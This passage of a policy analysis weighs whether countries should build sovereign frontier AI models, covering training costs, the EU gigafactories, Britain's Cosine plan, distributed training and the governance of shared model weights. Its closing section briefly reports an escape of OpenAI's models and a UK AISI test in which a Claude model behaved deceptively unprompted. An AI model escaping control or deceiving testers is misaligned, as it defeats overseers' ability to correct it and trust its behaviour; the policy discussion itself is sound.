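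South Korea's A.X K1 is one of the larger ones, with 519 billion weights, of which it uses 33 billion at a time. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained it for about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips. That is 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours, or $5 million to $8 million at an assumed $3 an hour, before staff, data and experiments. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the active weights times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. With 10 trillion tokens, this gives:

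6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released in 2025, is about 250 times higher.

A model can be useful even if it is behind the frontier. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that it does this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

### Four national and regional programmes

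The table compares the UAE, the EU, Japan and India. Its figures come mainly from CNAS and Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Programme | Money | Chips and power | Models | What stays foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | About $148 billion reportedly deployed since early 2024, at home and abroad | More than 4,000 Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi's government cloud; a 5-gigawatt campus planned | Falcon, an open-weight family | Chips, Oracle's cloud, US export conditions |
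| EU | €200 billion target for AI investment; about €30 billion sought for gigafactories | 19 public centres; up to seven larger sites planned, with at least 100,000 chips each | Mistral's commercial models, among others | Chips and the five largest cloud providers |
| Japan | With the UAE, nearly two-thirds of all the money that CNAS tracks | Selected domestic computing projects | Selected domestic models | Parts from global supply chains |
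| India | No reliable total | Public computing clusters and a supercomputer financed by the UAE | Sarvam, for Indian languages, and Param2 | Chips, American clouds and some of the capital |

Much of this money may never be spent. CNAS counts early promises, signed contracts and actual spending together because its sources often don't distinguish them. The UAE's $148 billion also includes investments abroad, which add no capacity at home.

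*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission opened the bidding on 30 July with only about €1 billion committed. The EU and its member states would contribute about €10 billion, and the Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. If the full €30 billion arrives, each of the seven sites will get about €4.3 billion, a plausible price for 100,000 chips and the equipment around them.

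Even together, the seven sites would be modest by American standards. They would have at least 700,000 chips, while Woodward and Rogoyski put SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone at about 550,000. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, mentions Europe's high electricity prices, which would add to running costs. The think tank interface also objects that the plan seems to treat a lack of compute as Europe's main problem in AI.

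Japan aims to have fallbacks in selected areas while staying part of global supply chains. India focuses more on putting AI to use. Its government supports models for Indian languages in health and education, where a global developer may have little reason to specialise. According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, India relies on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for much of its cloud computing and on Nvidia and AMD for chips.

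### Britain's industry-led plan

On 8 June 2026, four days before the American order, a British start-up called Cosine announced a plan for a national frontier model, Lumen Sovereign. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that eleven organisations, including BT, HSBC and BAE Systems, signed memoranda to help shape it. Such memoranda usually don't oblige anyone to pay.

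Cosine plans to train the model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. That is 1% of the number at Colossus 2, so a specialised model for banks and defence companies seems more realistic than one that matches frontier models.

The government has promised other support, including £400 million for computing that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, pledged as Cosine announced its plan. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the wider programme at £1.1 billion. The UK Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million to invest in start-ups and offers up to a million chip-hours, about half of what A.X K1's main training run used.

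Supporters want much more. In an open letter, technology executives warned that Britain could lose resilience and influence (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). In October a council of government advisers warned that without urgent action Britain could become merely a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

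### The proposal for a multinational partnership

Several countries could also build a frontier model together. In *Access is Not Safety*, an essay published by Uppsala University, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose a partnership of mid-sized economies that would start with a few members and add more. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, while others contributed more chips or specialised data. Members would be guaranteed access to the partnership's models and a say in how it trained them.

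The essay builds on *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a longer memo by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They argue that a training run costs the same however many countries later use the model, and they project that a leading run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028. Ten equal partners would each pay $660 million, plus the cost of their own inference.

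These projections already look low. The memo projected that the leading computing cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. At Woodward and Rogoyski's price of $3 billion to $5 billion per 100,000 chips, Colossus 2 would cost $16.5 billion to $27.5 billion today. The memo also projected five European gigafactories by 2027, but the Commission did not start taking bids for them until July 2026.

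Abecassis and colleagues are also optimistic about talent. They found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The count includes people who have already left for American companies, so it measures how many a partnership could try to recruit. Good pay and a public mission might attract some, but those researchers would also want enough compute.

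### How distributed training works

Training a frontier model normally requires tens of thousands of chips at one site, because the chips have to exchange results after every small step and links between countries are too slow for this. Distributed training reduces how often chips at different sites need to communicate.

In a method called DiLoCo, each site starts with an identical copy of the model and trains it on different data for perhaps 500 steps. The sites then average their changes, update their copies and repeat the process. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* reports that this cut the data sent between sites by a factor of 500 with a small loss of performance.

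The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the loss grows smoothly in between, seven sites with 100,000 chips each would train about as well as one site with 480,000. If all seven gigafactories worked on nothing else and used chips similar to those in Colossus 2, they would then fall slightly short of it.

Nobody has publicly shown that the newest techniques for decentralised training work at the scale of the largest frontier runs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, which many contributors trained in different places, but that model has only 10 billion weights. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyses a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run, about 100 times larger than Grok 4's. That run would use 3.7 million chips, far more than Europe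 has.

Distributed training helps more with securing electricity and political agreement. *Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND report (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), finds that power companies are more willing to connect several smaller sites than a single enormous one. Several countries can also process the connection requests at the same time. Governments may find it easier to agree if each gets a data centre and its jobs.

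Pooling chips does not increase their total number, and Europe has far fewer than the United States. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele count about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation in Europe at the start of 2026 and 1.4 million in the United States. They expect Europe to have 3.2 million by 2030, including planned sites, and the United States at least 19.4 million. Europe's total would rise from about an eleventh of the American total to about a sixth, but the absolute gap would be more than twelve times larger. The 1.4 million figure is lower than Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI alone was using in December 2025, so it must leave out many chips. Unless the European figure is just as incomplete, the real gap is wider.

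### Who controls a shared model in a crisis

Abecassis and colleagues want quick decisions and a management that can operate freely under the oversight of member states. They leave the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. They don't say who could veto a use of the models or what would happen if a member left.

Who holds the weights matters most, because anyone with a usable copy can keep running the model. The table compares three arrangements the founders could consider.

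| Who holds the weights | A member loses contact with the others | A member is careless or hostile | A member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central site | It loses the model | The model is safer, unless that member is the host | It leaves without a copy |
| Every member | It keeps running its copy | It can leak the model or remove its safeguards | It keeps a copy that slowly becomes outdated |
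| Every member, encrypted, with the key split among them | It can't unlock its copy alone | Several members would have to cooperate to misuse it | Its copy is useless unless enough others agree |

DiLoCo pushes a partnership towards the second arrangement, because each site has a complete copy of the model during training. A government that seized the site on its territory could get a nearly current model. This reassures a small member that fears being cut off, but it gives spies more places to steal from. A partnership could instead train at three or four well-guarded sites and give each member a finished copy to run on secure government machines. This would protect members from being cut off and leave fewer training sites to defend.

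Voting rules also affect whether members can use a shared model in a crisis. Suppose seven members vote on an urgent military use, and each has a 10% chance of objecting, independently of the others. Requiring unanimity would allow the use only 48% of the time (0.9⁷), while requiring five of the seven to agree would allow it 97% of the time. Real objections are not independent, because a war that divides the members may produce several at once.

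In joint European defence projects, one partner can block another's exports. Germany held up a British sale of Eurofighter jets to Saudi Arabia for years before dropping its objection in January 2024. A state that wants assured supply of a shared model should insist that no partner can veto ordinary use within that state's borders. A joint vote makes more sense for exporting the model or publishing its weights. If testers find a serious danger, a small number of members should be able to pause a new release, but resuming it should require a larger majority.

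Britain helped pay for the Galileo satellite system but lost access to its encrypted government service when it left the EU. A country leaving an AI partnership could face the same problem, so the partners could agree in advance that a departing member keeps its latest copy of the model for domestic use, loses future versions, and keeps its computing site available to the others for a year. Without the last condition, a member with many chips could threaten to leave whenever it lost a vote.

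If one of seven sites went offline, training could probably continue about 12% more slowly, provided the software was designed for this. That makes a distributed project harder to stop than one with a single large site. But an American refusal to sell more chips would affect every site at once. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) warns that the United States is assembling the legal tools to cut off access to AI infrastructure. The chips already at each site would keep working for some years, but the partnership would fall further behind as American companies bought newer ones.

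### The case for building

Abecassis and colleagues argue that states without their own frontier models must either depend on foreign ones or go without and be weaker. They expect security agencies to press developers to stop publishing open-weight models as these become more dangerous. A country that has never trained a large model couldn't quickly build replacements.

Building a model also improves a country's bargaining position. In the earlier example of Arden, a cut-off would cost the producer country's companies $1.5 billion in lost profit, assuming a quarter of customers would leave for good. If Arden had a good model of its own, so that half would leave instead, the loss would rise to $2.75 billion. Arden's threat to withhold a chip component added another $1.5 billion, for a total of $4.25 billion. This is slightly more than the $4 billion the producer hoped to gain, so it would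 keep its promise even without Arden's neighbours.

The skills would be useful even if the model disappointed. Engineers who have trained a large model are better at testing foreign ones, adapting open weights and noticing when a supplier's claims are doubtful. Abecassis and colleagues stress that a partnership that missed the frontier would still attract researchers and produce good datasets. But they concede that only models competitive with the frontier would reduce members' risk of becoming dependent and weak. They are probably right about cyber defence, but that standard seems too strict for translation and office work, where a year-old model can be enough.

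### The case against building

A country can train its own model for much less money if it accepts being a year behind the leaders. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so matching a frontier model a year later takes about 35% of the original compute. The leaders' training costs grow 2.4 to 3.5 times in that year, so a country a year behind would pay roughly 10 to 15% of what the leaders currently pay for a training run. But the best open-weight models are only about three months behind and are free to download, so for now the country would be paying for a worse model in order to control how new versions are made.

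The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, argues that most countries gain more from using AI widely than from trying to build the best model. Its report *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to secure access to frontier models, build smaller models for local needs and keep some computing at home for essential services. The $6.6 billion projected for one training run in 2028 would pay for Arden's $30 million-a-year fallback for 220 years.

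Five months before the June order, the institute advised securing access first, but access proved less dependable than it had hoped. Its argument about adoption still holds, because a hospital gains nothing from a national model that its staff don't use. In *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT*, the institute proposes a national open-source AI lab for Britain, which would keep some of the skills without the cost of a frontier model.

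*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by the think tanks Brookings and CEPS, concludes that almost no country can control every part of AI. It warns of data centres and models that few people use, and favours "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies, spreads them among partners and makes suppliers easier to replace. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would lose business if countries built their own systems, donate to both think tanks. The report states that donations did not influence its findings, and CNAS's figures on foreign partners support its main point. The executives who asked Britain for £20 billion may have a financial interest in countries building their own systems.

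CSET likewise argues that countries that aren't at the frontier may gain more from adopting AI quickly than from pursuing sovereignty. It describes most national strategies as "partial sovereignty", in which a country controls some parts of AI and depends on others for the rest. *RAND Europe's Response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Shamir and Negele, 2025) suggests that the EU should try to become indispensable in selected parts of AI. This could give Europe bargaining power at lower cost than building a frontier model, but it would not provide a model for tasks such as translating documents or finding software flaws if access were cut off.

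The case for building a frontier model depends heavily on whether good open-weight models will remain available. While they do, most countries would do better to adapt them and spend the savings on adoption and domestic inference. A country can still pay a small team to train modest models from scratch, as South Korea has done, so that it has experienced people if new open-weight models stop coming out. Adding the chips and power for a frontier model would take years, so a larger group of countries has more reason to prepare sites and agree on rules early.

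### Would more frontier developers make the world safer?

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that access alone leaves dependent states with no say in how developers train and test dangerous systems. They cite the escape of OpenAI's models in July and a UK AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 behaved deceptively without specific prompting. A partnership of democracies could put more effort into making its models trustworthy because it would not depend on beating competitors to market. They admit, however, that a partnership would not favour safety by default, because its members would be spending billions to catch up and their governments would want results.

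Another frontier developer would also add to the risk. More people could make a serious mistake, spies would have another set of weights to steal, and the existing companies might shorten their tests to stay ahead. Distributed training makes this worse. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that a run spread over several ordinary data centres may be harder for outsiders to detect or shut down.

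Abecassis and colleagues expect that differing interests among members would make it harder to withhold a model from other countries. That would help a country facing an unfair cut-off, but disagreement among members could also delay withdrawing a dangerous model.

A shared project would probably be safer than several separate national ones, because it would have fewer sets of weights to protect and could bring its best testers together. It is harder to argue that a shared project would be safer than no new frontier developer. A partnership that stayed a year behind the leading developers would add little danger, since others would already have released similar models, and it would still train people who can judge the leaders' work. If it reached the frontier, it would face the same pressure to release quickly as the leaders do. Members could reduce that danger by agreeing, before the first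 large run, on independent tests and on who can stop a release.
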